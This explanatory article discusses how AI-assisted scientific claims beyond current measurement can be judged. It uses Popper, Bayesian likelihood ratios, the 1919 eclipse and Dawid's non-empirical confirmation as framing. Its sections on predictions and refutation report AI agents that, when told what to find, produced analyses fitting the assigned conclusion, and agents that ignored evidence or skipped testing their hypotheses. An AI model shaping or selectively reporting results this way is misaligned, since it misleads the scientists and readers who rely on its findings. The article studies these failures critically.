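# How people can check an AI system's scientific claims about things that cannot yet be measured

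## What it means for a scientific claim to be beyond measurement

Scientists usually settle a claim about the world by working out what an instrument should show if the claim is true, taking a measurement, and revising the claim if the result doesn't match. An untested claim is a claim about something in the world that no available instrument or experiment can yet measure. Science has always had some of these, but since about 2025, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have been adding them faster than people can examine them. Philosophers have long asked what besides a measurement could give anyone good reason to believe such a claim, and the question now has practical importance.

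For example, Chandrasekaran (2026) proposed a quantum theory of gravity in a November preprint, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. Such a theory would join general relativity (gravity as the curvature of space and time) to quantum mechanics (the behavior of matter at very small scales), and physicists have looked for one for about a century. Chandrasekaran argues that a region of spacetime with a given maximum size has only finitely many independent quantum states. A quantity defined on finitely many states can take only finitely many values, so under this proposal the area of a surface in that region changes in steps rather than continuously.

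Chandrasekaran developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, over many months and about 400 million tokens (the word fragments such models read and write). The claim is therefore only partly the work of an AI system. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), Chandrasekaran, who works at OpenAI, had said a month earlier that the physicist usually picks the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether an answer matters, while the AI agents calculate, try other approaches and review arguments.

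Nobody can look for the steps, because quantum effects of gravity should become strong at around the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ meters, which is about twenty powers of ten smaller than a proton. Physicists still had opinions about the preprint within days. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, judged that it does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. Oppenheim, who works on a rival theory, had a group of AI agents list the known obstacles to this style of approach. They found 21, and by the agents' count Chandrasekaran solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes a way past six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim had not checked every detail of the count. The mathematician Peter Woit, replying to readers of Woit (2026), *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, saw no reason to spend time on the preprint, because he had watched thousands of similar claims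 come to nothing over his career. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reported the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer's objection that the preprint contains no testable hypotheses.

None of these three kinds of reason is a measurement. They can help a person decide whether to accept the claim (believe it) and whether to pursue it (judge it worth further work). These are separate decisions, because a person can sensibly pursue an idea that is probably false.

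### Why a thing cannot be measured

The steps in area are too small to measure. In particle physics, probing shorter distances takes higher energies, and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the most powerful accelerator in operation, would need roughly a thousand trillion times more energy per collision to reach the Planck scale. In Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the physicist Kevin Goldstein called this the biggest obstacle to a theory of quantum gravity. Other things are too far away to measure. In all these cases, people know what they would like to measure but lack the equipment.

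Claims about the past are different because no equipment can measure a past event directly. A chemist can show that a reaction produces self-copying molecules in a flask today, but can check whether that reaction started life on Earth some four billion years ago only if it left a trace.

Some claims can be measured with existing tools, but only after a long wait. Doctors can diagnose dementia, but if an AI system proposes that a drug taken from age forty prevents dementia at eighty, testing the claim directly would take forty years. Ethical and practical limits can also prevent direct tests. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) note in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that clinical researchers consider randomized trials the gold standard but often have to rely on observational studies, where a confounder (a third factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome)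 can mislead them.

The claims that are hardest to settle are those where nobody agrees what would count as measuring the thing. For example, researchers may disagree about how to tell whether an octopus feels pain. One would accept wound-guarding as a sign, another would want to find particular brain structures, and a third doubts that any outward sign could settle it. More data does not help them until they agree on what the data would mean. Quantum gravity has this problem too, to a lesser degree. The mathematician Jonathan Shock told Head Topics that there is no agreed statement of what a theory of quantum gravity would have to prove.

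People can easily mistake the lack of an instrument for a permanent barrier to measurement. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote, in the second volume of the *Cours de philosophie positive*, that astronomers might learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars but could never study their chemical composition. His reasoning was sensible, because only light reaches us from the stars and chemists in 1835 needed a physical sample. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element, when heated, gives off light at its own set of wavelengths, and that a cooler vapor of the same element absorbs those wavelengths. Scientists could therefore use the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight to identify elements in the Sun. By 1864 William Huggins and William Allen Miller were reporting sodium, magnesium and iron in the star Aldebaran.

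Comte was right that only light reaches us from the stars. His mistake was to assume that light carries no chemical information, an assumption he had no reason to notice. Joseph Fraunhofer had published a map of the dark lines in the sun's spectrum in 1817, eighteen years before Comte wrote, but nobody yet knew how to interpret them.

Comte's failed prediction doesn't show that everything called unmeasurable will eventually be measured, since people retell it because it failed so fast. A claim that something can never be measured is weak if it rests on the lack of a known method, because it mostly reflects what people had thought of at the time. It is stronger if it follows from well-tested physics. For example, if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, light leaving sufficiently distant galaxies today will never reach Earth, however good our telescopes become.

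String theory replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings. Critics have long called it untestable, but that may be changing. King's College London's *String theory finally testable with power of AI* (2026) announced that physicists had used AI tools and a candidate for dark matter, the unseen matter that makes up most of the mass of galaxies, to test the extra dimensions of space that the theory requires. A university press release is weak evidence for such a large claim, and a test of extra dimensions bears on string theory only under further assumptions. Still, Comte failed to imagine this kind of indirect test.

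### When the data fit more than one theory

Suppose the contents of a sealed box weigh 600 grams. Ana thinks the box holds three 200-gram balls, and Ben thinks it holds two 300-gram balls. Both theories fit the measurement, but they cannot both be true. Philosophers use the term "underdetermination" for cases like this, where the available data fit two or more incompatible theories.

To get from "three balls of 200 grams" to "the scale will show 600", Ana also has to assume that the scale works and that the figure for the empty box's weight is right. Assumptions like these, which a person needs in order to draw a prediction from a theory, are called auxiliary assumptions. If the scale had shown 650, Ana could have kept the theory that the box held three balls and blamed the scale. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment tests a theory together with its auxiliary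 assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is wrong.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are the odds on the claim before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

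Suppose a box holds either two or three balls, and Ana starts with odds of 1 to 4 on three, a probability of 20 percent. A reading of 600 grams is equally probable with two balls or three, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4, even if Ana weighs the box a hundred more times. Ana then tilts the box and hears three knocks. Three balls would make three knocks 60 percent of the time, and two balls would make them 10 percent of the time, because one might bounce. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so the odds on three balls become 6 to 4, a probability of 60 percent.

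Then Ben notices a loose hinge. Suppose there is an even chance that the noise came from the hinge, and that a rattling hinge gives three knocks 40 percent of the time, whatever is in the box. The probability of three knocks is now 0.5 with three balls (half of 0.6 plus half of 0.4) and 0.25 with two. The ratio falls from 6 to 2, and Ana's odds for three balls become 2 to 4, or 33 percent. Doubt about the auxiliary assumption has removed most of the support the knocks seemed to give.

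Most of what physicists can measure about gravity does not distinguish between theories of quantum gravity. Einstein used general relativity to calculate a shift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, that Newton's theory had not accounted for, and this was strong evidence for his theory over Newton's. But string theory and its main competitor, loop quantum gravity, both aim to reproduce general relativity at ordinary scales. Insofar as they succeed, they predict the same orbit, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the measurement favors neither. Farmer wrote in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Science 2.0, 2026) that physicists lack experimental evidence showing which of the frameworks is right, if any.

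The same arithmetic applies to the results that Chandrasekaran offers as support. At low energies, the theory yields Einstein's equations with a first quantum correction. It also yields the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole (roughly, a count of its hidden internal states) and a correction to that formula that another physicist, Ashoke Sen, had derived by a different method. Passing these tests gives the theory some support, because failing them would count against it, but it doesn't favor the theory over a rival that also passes. And since nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, the entropy results show only that one calculation agrees with others. Oppenheim disputes even the first result, arguing that it relies on a mathematical object, the Hamiltonian operator, that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

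When the likelihood ratio is close to 1, the posterior odds are nearly the same as the prior odds. Woit's dismissal rests on prior odds, which he puts very low because thousands of proposals of this type have failed. A reader who starts with higher odds can read the same 80-odd pages and still disagree with Woit as much as before.

### What changes when an AI system makes the claim

None of this depends on whether a person or an AI came up with the claim. But AI does change the conditions under which people judge claims, first by increasing the number of them. From January to October 2026, physicists posted about 30 percent more papers in high-energy theory to the main preprint server than in the same months of 2025, according to Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8 percent. The Harvard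 physicist Matthew Schwartz called many of the new papers poorly written but probably solid, though no one can be sure because no one has time to read them all.

AI systems produce hypotheses quickly and in bulk, but checking them still relies on slow work by experts, a problem Cornelio and colleagues call a verification bottleneck. They observe that in drug discovery and materials science, "discovery" now often means proposing a candidate, before anyone has shown that it works. In *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, co-author Cory-Wright argues that ideas are no longer the main constraint on research, because laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot grow as fast as ideas do. *AI for Science*, a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, asks how scientists should act on AI-generated claims when the truth is "expensive, delayed, incomplete,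 or unavailable". Most writing on the bottleneck concerns cases where the truth is expensive or delayed, but for claims that cannot yet be tested, it is unavailable.

Even when a result is pure calculation, people can take much longer to check it than an AI system takes to produce it. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that in early 2026 an internal OpenAI model took 12 hours to prove a result about gluons, the particles that bind the atomic nucleus. The physicists involved then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes two AI models that drafted a paper on high-energy physics within hours, which people then needed weeks to check. AI can speed up the checking of calculations, though not the building of an accelerator where a claim needs one to be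 tested. The physicist Andreas Karch told Understanding AI that he runs one old paper a day through GPT-6 Astra to look for missed errors, and that it has something to point out in nearly every one.

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a programming language called Lean, so a reader can trust the result without trusting the author. Cornelio and colleagues explain that this does not carry over to the natural sciences in general because there is no agreed set of axioms to start from. They give the example of quantum mechanics and gravity, which are inconsistent with each other. Chandrasekaran's theory is meant to resolve this inconsistency. A proof checker also cannot settle whether a piece of mathematics describes what people claim it describes. For example, OpenAI presented part of a 1,147-page AI-generated manuscript as a completion of the Standard Model, the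 accepted theory of particles, but Woit objected that the construction contains no Higgs field and so has nothing to do with the Standard Model.

A second change is that language models write fluently. A long, orderly derivation used to be some evidence of competence, because producing one took years of training and then months or years of work. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, quoted in Rzeczpospolita, estimated that the work in Chandrasekaran's preprint would once have taken years and now takes perhaps a few months. One of Woit's readers defended the preprint as clearly written and well explained. Earlier in the same discussion, Woit had warned that language models are extremely good at producing text that looks valuable when it is not. If he is right, clear prose is now nearly as likely to accompany a false theory as a true one, so its likelihood ratio has moved closer to 1.

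People may also be unable to follow the reasoning behind a claim. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone asks what happens to physics if AI produces answers that people do not, or cannot, understand. Logan Wright, a physicist at Yale, expects AI systems to soon design experiments that humans cannot understand, and The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* treats it as an open question whether the results would count as science. Chandrasekaran's preprint is an easier case because it has a human author who can answer questions about it, and critics objected to specific points in it within a day.

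Researchers and philosophers have proposed several substitutes for the missing measurement. The strictest view is that a claim deserves no belief until it yields a measurable prediction that would count for or against it. The prediction must state a quantity, a margin of error and a method of observation. Others would also accept indirect evidence, which bears on a claim without measuring the thing the claim is about. People can also judge the source, giving a system that has been right on many testable questions some trust on untestable ones. They may also be able to check the argument by going through the system's reasoning and looking for a step that fails.

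## The view that a claim must make a measurable prediction before it is believed

On the strictest of the four views, nobody should believe a claim about the world until a measurable prediction drawn from it has passed a test. People who hold this view allow speculation, but they don't accept elegance, a long and careful derivation, or anything else as a substitute for the test.

### Risky predictions

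The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument for this view. As a young man he did social work with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who traced much of human behavior to feelings of inferiority. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalled telling Adler in 1919 about a child who did not seem to fit the theory. Adler explained the case easily, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience too.

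Popper objected that Adler's theory would have fitted any child. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save a child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior. The first may need to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. If a theory fits every outcome equally well, seeing one of those outcomes gives a likelihood ratio of about 1. Multiplying a thousand ratios of 1 still gives 1, so Adler's thousand confirmations would not have supported his theory.

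Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the Sun bends passing starlight by a definite amount, so a clear finding of no bending would have refuted it. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, meaning one that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail. He said he was trying to separate science from pseudo-science, not to decide when a theory is true or acceptable. Requiring a measurable prediction before believing a claim therefore goes further than Popper's criterion, though it relies on his account of which confirmations count.

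Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, applied the criterion to string theory and to the multiverse, the idea that there are countless other universes we cannot observe. Some physicists had begun to argue that a sufficiently elegant and explanatory theory need not be tested by experiment. Ellis and Silk replied by listing elegant theories that turned out to be wrong, including the SU(5) theory of the 1970s, which joined three of the four forces of nature in a compact mathematical structure. SU(5) implied that protons decay, though very rarely. In the 1980s physicists watched tanks holding thousands of tons of water and did not see protons decay at the predicted rate. Ellis and Silk would ask anyone defending a theory what evidence would persuade them to abandon it, and they do not count the theory as scientific if nothing would.

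GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each about a day's work for a leading expert, at an average cost of under $3, according to Understanding AI. Hontas Farmer, writing for Science 2.0, still holds that calculation alone cannot show how nature works, whether an AI system or a person does it, because consistent mathematics can describe a universe that is not ours. Kenneth Chang and Katrina Miller draw the same contrast between physics and mathematics in a New York Times article, which also appears in *紐時賞析／AI已顛覆數學界 下一個會是物理學嗎* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

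Physicists' reaction to one recent proof fits this view. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the mathematical soundness of Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists already trusted the equations because their predictions match experiments extremely well, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work.

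### What a prediction has to state

Einstein's theory predicted that light grazing the edge of the Sun should bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, roughly the angle between the two sides of a small coin seen from two kilometers away. Stars near the Sun in the sky should therefore appear slightly farther from it than their positions measured at night would imply. "The Sun bends starlight" is too vague to be a useful prediction, because almost any displacement of a star would fit it. Astronomers could photograph such stars only during a total eclipse, and they got a good chance on May 29, 1919.

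| What the prediction has to state | Light bending in 1919 |
|---|---|
| The quantity | The angle by which the Sun bends light passing its edge |
| Its value and margin | 1.75 arcseconds, with nearly all the uncertainty coming from the photographs |
| What rival theories expect | About 0.87 arcseconds on a Newtonian estimate, or zero if gravity does not affect light |
| The instrument | Telescopes that photograph the stars during the eclipse and again at night |
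| The refuting result | A reliable reading near 0.87 or zero |

AI-generated hypotheses can be imprecise about what they predict. Wu and Rajtmajer's *From Philosophy to NLU* reproduces one from a system called SciAgents, which proposed that adding materials modeled on living tissue to microfluidic chips (chips with tiny channels for liquid) will "significantly enhance" how well they transfer heat. Improvements of 5 percent and 500 percent would both fit this hypothesis. Chandrasekaran's claim about area is more definite, because it names a quantity and differs from the rival expectation that area varies continuously, but no instrument can yet test it.

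In 1919 British astronomers sent teams to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, and to Sobral in Brazil. Clouds spoiled most of the photographs on Príncipe, and the two usable plates gave 1.61 ± 0.30 arcseconds. At Sobral a small backup lens gave 1.98 ± 0.16. The main telescope there produced blurred images and a figure of 0.93, which the astronomers set aside, as *A Century of Light-Bending Measurements* (2020) recounts.

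These numbers are enough to work out likelihood ratios. If measurement errors follow a bell curve and the margin is one standard deviation, the ratio for Einstein's value over the Newtonian one is

exp[(*n*² − *e*²) / 2]

where *n* and *e* are the distances, counted in margins, from the reading to the Newtonian and Einsteinian values. The Príncipe reading is about 2.5 margins from 0.87 and 0.5 from 1.75, which gives a ratio of about 19. The small Sobral lens gives about ten billion. Astronomers of the period usually quoted a narrower margin, the "probable error", and if these margins are of that kind the ratios fall to about 4 and 35,000.

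The larger figures are reliable only if nothing was wrong with the lens. If there was a 1-in-20 chance that a fault would have raised the reading to about 2 whichever theory was true, then the reading had a probability of at least 5 percent under the Newtonian theory, and the ratio cannot be more than 20. A more precise measurement with the same lens would not raise that limit, but a measurement with a different instrument could. Astronomers have since confirmed Einstein's value many times with much better instruments.

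### Why predicting usually counts for more than fitting

Astronomers had known about the 43-arcsecond discrepancy in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it. When a theory fits a fact already known, philosophers call it accommodation, and Farmer calls it postdiction. Einstein's case was unusually good because he adjusted nothing to get the number, but physicists still wanted a prediction as well.

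*100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) notes that Einstein's original prediction for the bending of light was only half as large. He doubled it to 1.75 arcseconds when he completed the theory in 1915. If someone had already measured that value, people could reasonably have suspected him of changing the theory to match, but nobody had measured it yet.

A match is stronger evidence when the prediction came before the measurement, because no one could have chosen the theory for already fitting the result. The timing doesn't matter in itself. Suppose an AI system generates a thousand false theories, and each has a 1 percent chance of matching some known number by luck. About ten will match, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. Developers who announce only a match would therefore almost certainly have one to announce,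 even if every theory were false. If they instead pick one theory before anyone knows the number, and that theory is false, it has only a 1 percent chance of matching.

Outsiders rarely know how many theories a system tried. Farmer would want to know this number, whether the observation was in the training data, and whether the developers used it to evaluate or improve the model. A language model's training data may include a paper that contains the answer, and its developers may be unable to identify that paper. Farmer would be persuaded by a numerical prediction with its uncertainty, published before the data exist and then checked by independent experimenters. Chandrasekaran's supporting results do not meet this standard because Einstein's equations and Sen's correction were both in the literature before the preprint.

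Choices made during an analysis can produce a fit too. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed and the other to find no link, using only choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first agent reported that each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per liter was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a 27-point depression questionnaire (*p* = 0.0006). The second reported no link (*p* = 0.855).

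The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the same units, the second agent's 95 percent interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect that small. But a reader who saw only one report would have drawn the conclusion its agent had been told to reach.

### Measuring a consequence instead of the claim

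Some claims have consequences that people can measure even when they cannot yet measure the core of the claim. These consequences are useful only if they depend on that core, but they often depend mainly on an auxiliary assumption.

Ellis and Silk discuss a case from string theory. The theory relies on supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry under which every kind of particle has a partner that nobody has yet seen. The Large Hadron Collider has found no partners. However, physicists who expected it to produce them had also assumed that the partners were light enough. Defenders of the theory can drop that assumption and say the partners are heavier. The result counts against the theory and the assumption taken together, but it mostly weakens the assumption.

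Two checks help show what a prediction tests. A person can drop the core claim, keep the auxiliary assumptions, and see whether the prediction still follows. If it does, the prediction's success is no evidence for the core claim. A person can also keep the core claim and try other reasonable auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction no longer follows, its failure is only weak evidence against the core claim.

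The imagined drug is supposed to prevent dementia at eighty if people start it at forty. Its proposers might predict that it will lower the blood level of a protein linked to the disease within two years. But the drug could do that just by binding the protein in the blood, without helping the brain. A better prediction would be that by age fifty, people taking the drug will have lost less tissue in the brain areas that dementia damages than people taking a placebo. Slower tissue loss might still not prevent dementia, but this prediction is much less likely than the first to come true if the drug does not work.

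A prediction may also follow from only one version of a claim. According to Ellis and Silk, a certain kind of curvature in space would refute the physicist Leonard Susskind's version of the multiverse but would prove nothing about the many other versions. Sometimes the only prediction that separates a theory from its rivals cannot be tested in practice. Farmer does not call a theory testable if the test needs an accelerator as big around as Earth's orbit, though someone may later find an indirect test.

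### Whether AI agents try to refute their own claims

Fa and Culjak want AI agents to do more of the work of refuting claims. They point out that an agent writing software gets constant correction because it can run each version and see it fail. But an agent analyzing existing data can keep changing the sample, the variables and the statistical model without any new measurement to rule anything out.

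An April 2026 paper proposed a "falsification-first" standard for claims that people make with an AI agent's help but without an experiment. Each claim would come with a record of a serious attempt to break it. The agent would propose other explanations and run checks that should make the result disappear if it came from a confounder, a skewed sample, a measurement error or an arbitrary choice of analysis. Journals would ask for a package that reviewers can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to attack the main claim. Scientists have long known that they should try to break their own claims, but they preferred to spend the time on the next paper. Agents make this easier because they can attack an analysis with as little effort as they need to produce one.

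POPPER, a system that Kexin Huang and colleagues built in 2025, already does part of this. It designs a series of tests that a hypothesis could fail and converts each result into an e-value, a score that averages no more than 1 if the hypothesis is false. The system can multiply the scores as it goes, and a false hypothesis has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a product of 20. Fa and Culjak report that POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians, in a fraction of the time. But its tests only analyze existing databases, so they cannot replace a new experiment. Fa and Culjak expect automated laboratories to fill this gap soon, but those laboratories cannot test a claim if the instrument it requires does not exist.

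Agents do not reliably look for refutations on their own. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as simulating molecules, mainly required carrying out a known procedure. Others required finding something hidden, such as which ions were in a simulated solution, where the agent had to choose chemical tests and had only a limited amount of solution to use. The researchers used three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, each with two kinds of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in the agents' records as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing, changing a belief and so on.

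In 68 percent of the records, the agent gathered a piece of evidence but did not use it. In 53 percent, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it, and this rose to 63 percent in tasks with something hidden. Agents revised a belief because evidence refuted it in 26 percent of the records, and used several independent tests on one hypothesis in 7 percent. Better scaffolding is unlikely to fix this, because the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success and the choice of scaffold for 1.5 percent. Giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run helped with routine procedures, but when agents had to identify ions or molecules, only a nearly complete solution helped.

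Some of these figures look worse than they are, because an agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise, and human scientists ignore awkward results too. One of the models under study also did the labeling. All three models are far behind the best models of late 2026, and the study's results don't establish how often newer ones behave this way. The 68 percent figure is the hardest to excuse, because the agents already had the evidence. Readers therefore cannot assume that an agent tried to refute a claim before presenting it, and they have reason to ask for a record of the attempts.

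### When the instrument takes the blame

Duhem's point about auxiliary assumptions is a serious problem for anyone who wants a failed prediction to settle whether a claim is false. For example, according to *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020), the plates from the main telescope at Sobral gave 0.93 arcseconds on one assumption about what had distorted the images and 1.52 on another. The first figure is close to the Newtonian value and the second is closer to Einstein's. The astronomers discarded both, and later critics accused Arthur Eddington, who led the Príncipe team and favored Einstein's theory, of throwing out data he did not like.

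The historical evidence mostly clears Eddington. Frank Dyson and Charles Davidson decided to reject the plates. Dyson did not share Eddington's enthusiasm for the theory, and Davidson, who had operated the telescope, had judged it untrustworthy before anyone analyzed the plates. *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007) concludes from the astronomers' letters that Dyson's staff at Greenwich worked on the Sobral data independently of Eddington. According to *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019), a later remeasurement of the rejected plates gave 1.55 ± 0.34 arcseconds, which is much closer to Einstein's value than the original 0.93.

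Popper knew that people can always rescue a theory by adding an assumption after it fails, and he thought that doing so lowers or destroys the theory's scientific status. Dyson also blamed an assumption, but he was right to, because Davidson had distrusted the telescope before seeing its result and other people could remeasure the plates. Without independent evidence of this kind, it is hard to know whether a rescue is reasonable. When astronomers blamed unseen planets for odd orbits, they found Neptune in one case and searched in vain for Vulcan in another.

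A failed prediction should usually lower confidence in a claim, but seldom to zero. How much it should fall depends on how well people can check the other assumptions behind the prediction. This is difficult in quantum gravity, because some of those assumptions are as far beyond measurement as the theory itself.

### True theories that come early

Critics also say that requiring a measurable prediction would reject true theories along with false ones. General relativity was as true in 1916, before anyone had measured the bending of starlight, as it was in 1920. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* points out that Ellis and Silk's standard would disqualify most of the leading theories of the previous 40 years. If even one of those theories is right, a physicist who follows the standard will refuse to believe something true, perhaps for life.

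Defenders of the strict view can reply that scientists may pursue a theory without accepting it. Popper recalled that few of his friends in 1919 would have said they believed Einstein's theory, though they were thrilled by it and studying it. British astronomers went to great trouble to test it before most of them were convinced. Popper even said that much of what Freud and Adler had seen was important and might one day have a place in a testable psychology. On this reading, people can keep working on string theory as long as they do not say it is true.

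This answers the complaint about lost theories fairly well, but people still have to choose which theories to pursue. AI can make that harder by producing many more hypotheses, which, as Anandkumar (2026) argues, does not help people find the right one. To choose sensibly, laboratories need some idea of which hypotheses are more likely to be true before testing them.

Some decisions cannot wait for the test. A forty-year-old who hears about the dementia drug must decide now whether to take it. Waiting to form an opinion until the trial ends forty years later has the same effect as deciding that the drug does not work.

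## The view that indirect evidence can justify belief before measurement

The philosopher of science Richard Dawid argues that people can have good reason to believe a theory before anyone tests it. He wanted to explain why many physicists have trusted string theory for decades without experimental support. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid, 2017) bases part of the case for such trust on how the research has gone. For example, physicists have looked for an alternative to string theory for decades and failed to find a good one. Dawid thinks this failure is evidence for string theory, even though the theory does not predict it.

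Dawid calls this "non-empirical confirmation", a name that has caused trouble because "confirm" has two meanings. Philosophers who use Bayes' rule say that evidence confirms a claim if it raises the claim's probability at all, while most scientists call a claim confirmed only when it is well established. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, complains that some string theorists were happy to blur the two meanings. Dawid says that such indirect evidence has never established a theory in any science, and he doesn't expect it to. He claims only that it can raise a theory's probability from low to substantial.

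The probability here is that the theory is viable, which is a weaker claim than that it is true. Dawid counts a theory as viable within some range, such as up to a certain particle energy, if its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect in that range. Newton's theory of gravity is viable for designing bridges, even though it is not strictly true.

### Evidence from how the research has gone

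In Dawid's no-alternatives argument, physicists search hard for many years for a theory that meets certain requirements, such as covering all four forces and agreeing with existing data, and find only one. If many theories could meet the requirements, someone would probably have found a second. So there are probably few such theories, which makes the one they found more likely to be right.

String theorists reason this way about gravity. When physicists treat particles as points and apply the methods that worked for the other forces to gravity, the calculations give infinities that physicists cannot remove. String theory avoids these infinities. Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, accepts that there are good reasons to think string theory is the only way to extend those methods to all four forces, provided that the principles behind the methods still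 hold at the smallest scales.

The meta-inductive argument relies on the field's record. If similar earlier theories usually passed once they could be tested, a new one probably will too. Dawid's main example is the Higgs mechanism, which nearly all particle physicists trusted before they found the Higgs particle in 2012.

The third argument applies when a theory explains something that nobody built it to explain. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count the hidden states of certain black holes. The count matched the standard formula for black hole entropy, which other physicists had derived without string theory.

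### Why the number of possible rivals matters

Dawid thinks all three observations are evidence about how many theories could fit the data. A search for rival theories is more likely to fail if few exist. A good record also suggests that there were few rivals, because if earlier problems had allowed many solutions, physicists would often have picked a wrong one and tests would have exposed it.

Unexpected explanations are harder to connect to the number of rival theories. If only two keys are possible and together they open ten locks, each must open at least five on average, so a key cut for one lock will probably open others. If a thousand keys are possible, each might open only one lock. Similarly, if few theories are possible and together they solve many problems, a theory built for one problem should turn out to solve several.

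Dawid admits that each argument is weak on its own. A search for alternative theories may fail because the problem is too hard for the people searching. The earlier theories that succeeded may be unlike the new one. And a theory may solve several problems because those problems share an underlying structure, in which case many other theories would solve them too.

The three arguments are stronger together, and Dawid concludes that string theory needs all of them. If physicists had been missing rivals to their earlier theories, those theories would not have kept passing tests. That record makes it less likely that incompetence explains their failure to find a rival to the latest theory. Failed searches for rivals also help people decide which earlier theories to compare with the new one. String theory is so much harder than its predecessors that the comparison may not be fair, but its unexpected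 explanations suggest that physicists understand it well enough to judge.

He gives elegance little weight, as Ellis and Silk do. Nobody has a clear measure of it or has shown that elegant theories tend to be viable. He also doubts that a theory gains support by leading to new mathematics, since a theory of a world more complicated than ours might lead to even more.

Dawid's best reply to the strict view concerns ordinary measurements. In Inference's *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), an exchange with George Ellis, he discusses the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. In the late 1990s two teams measured the brightness of distant exploding stars, and nobody seriously doubted the data. But astronomers took several years to rule out other explanations before they agreed on this conclusion. They also had to judge that nobody had overlooked a better explanation, which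 they could not establish by measurement. Dawid argues that if this kind of judgment is good science when data exist, people cannot dismiss it when data are missing.

Ellis replied that Dawid makes a good case that support for a theory can build up before any observation. The astronomers' situation was still different, because they had measurements that would have been very improbable if the universe's expansion were steadily slowing, and they needed the judgment about rivals only to interpret those measurements. A theory with no data of its own has to get nearly all its support from that judgment.

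Dawid is also less sure about claims that nobody could ever test. If physicists eventually test string theory, they will learn whether they were right to trust it on indirect evidence. They can never learn this about the other universes of the multiverse, and Dawid does not decide whether his arguments apply to claims about them.

### The no-alternatives argument in numbers

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that a failed search raises a theory's probability under certain assumptions:

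P(*T* | *F*) > P(*T*)

Here *T* means that the theory agrees with all past and future observations, and *F* means that scientists have looked for an alternative and not found one. The proof connects the two through the number of possible rivals. It assumes that *F* affects the probability of *T* only through that number, and that additional rivals never make *F* or *T* more likely. People must also be unsure how many rivals there are, and at least one number they consider possible must make both *F* and *T* less likely than a smaller possible number does. The theorem holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many rivals, as long as that person isn't certain of it.

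Scientists can always invent trivial variations on a theory, so the proof needs a rule for counting theories. Two theories that make the same predictions count as one, and changing the value of a constant does not produce a new theory.

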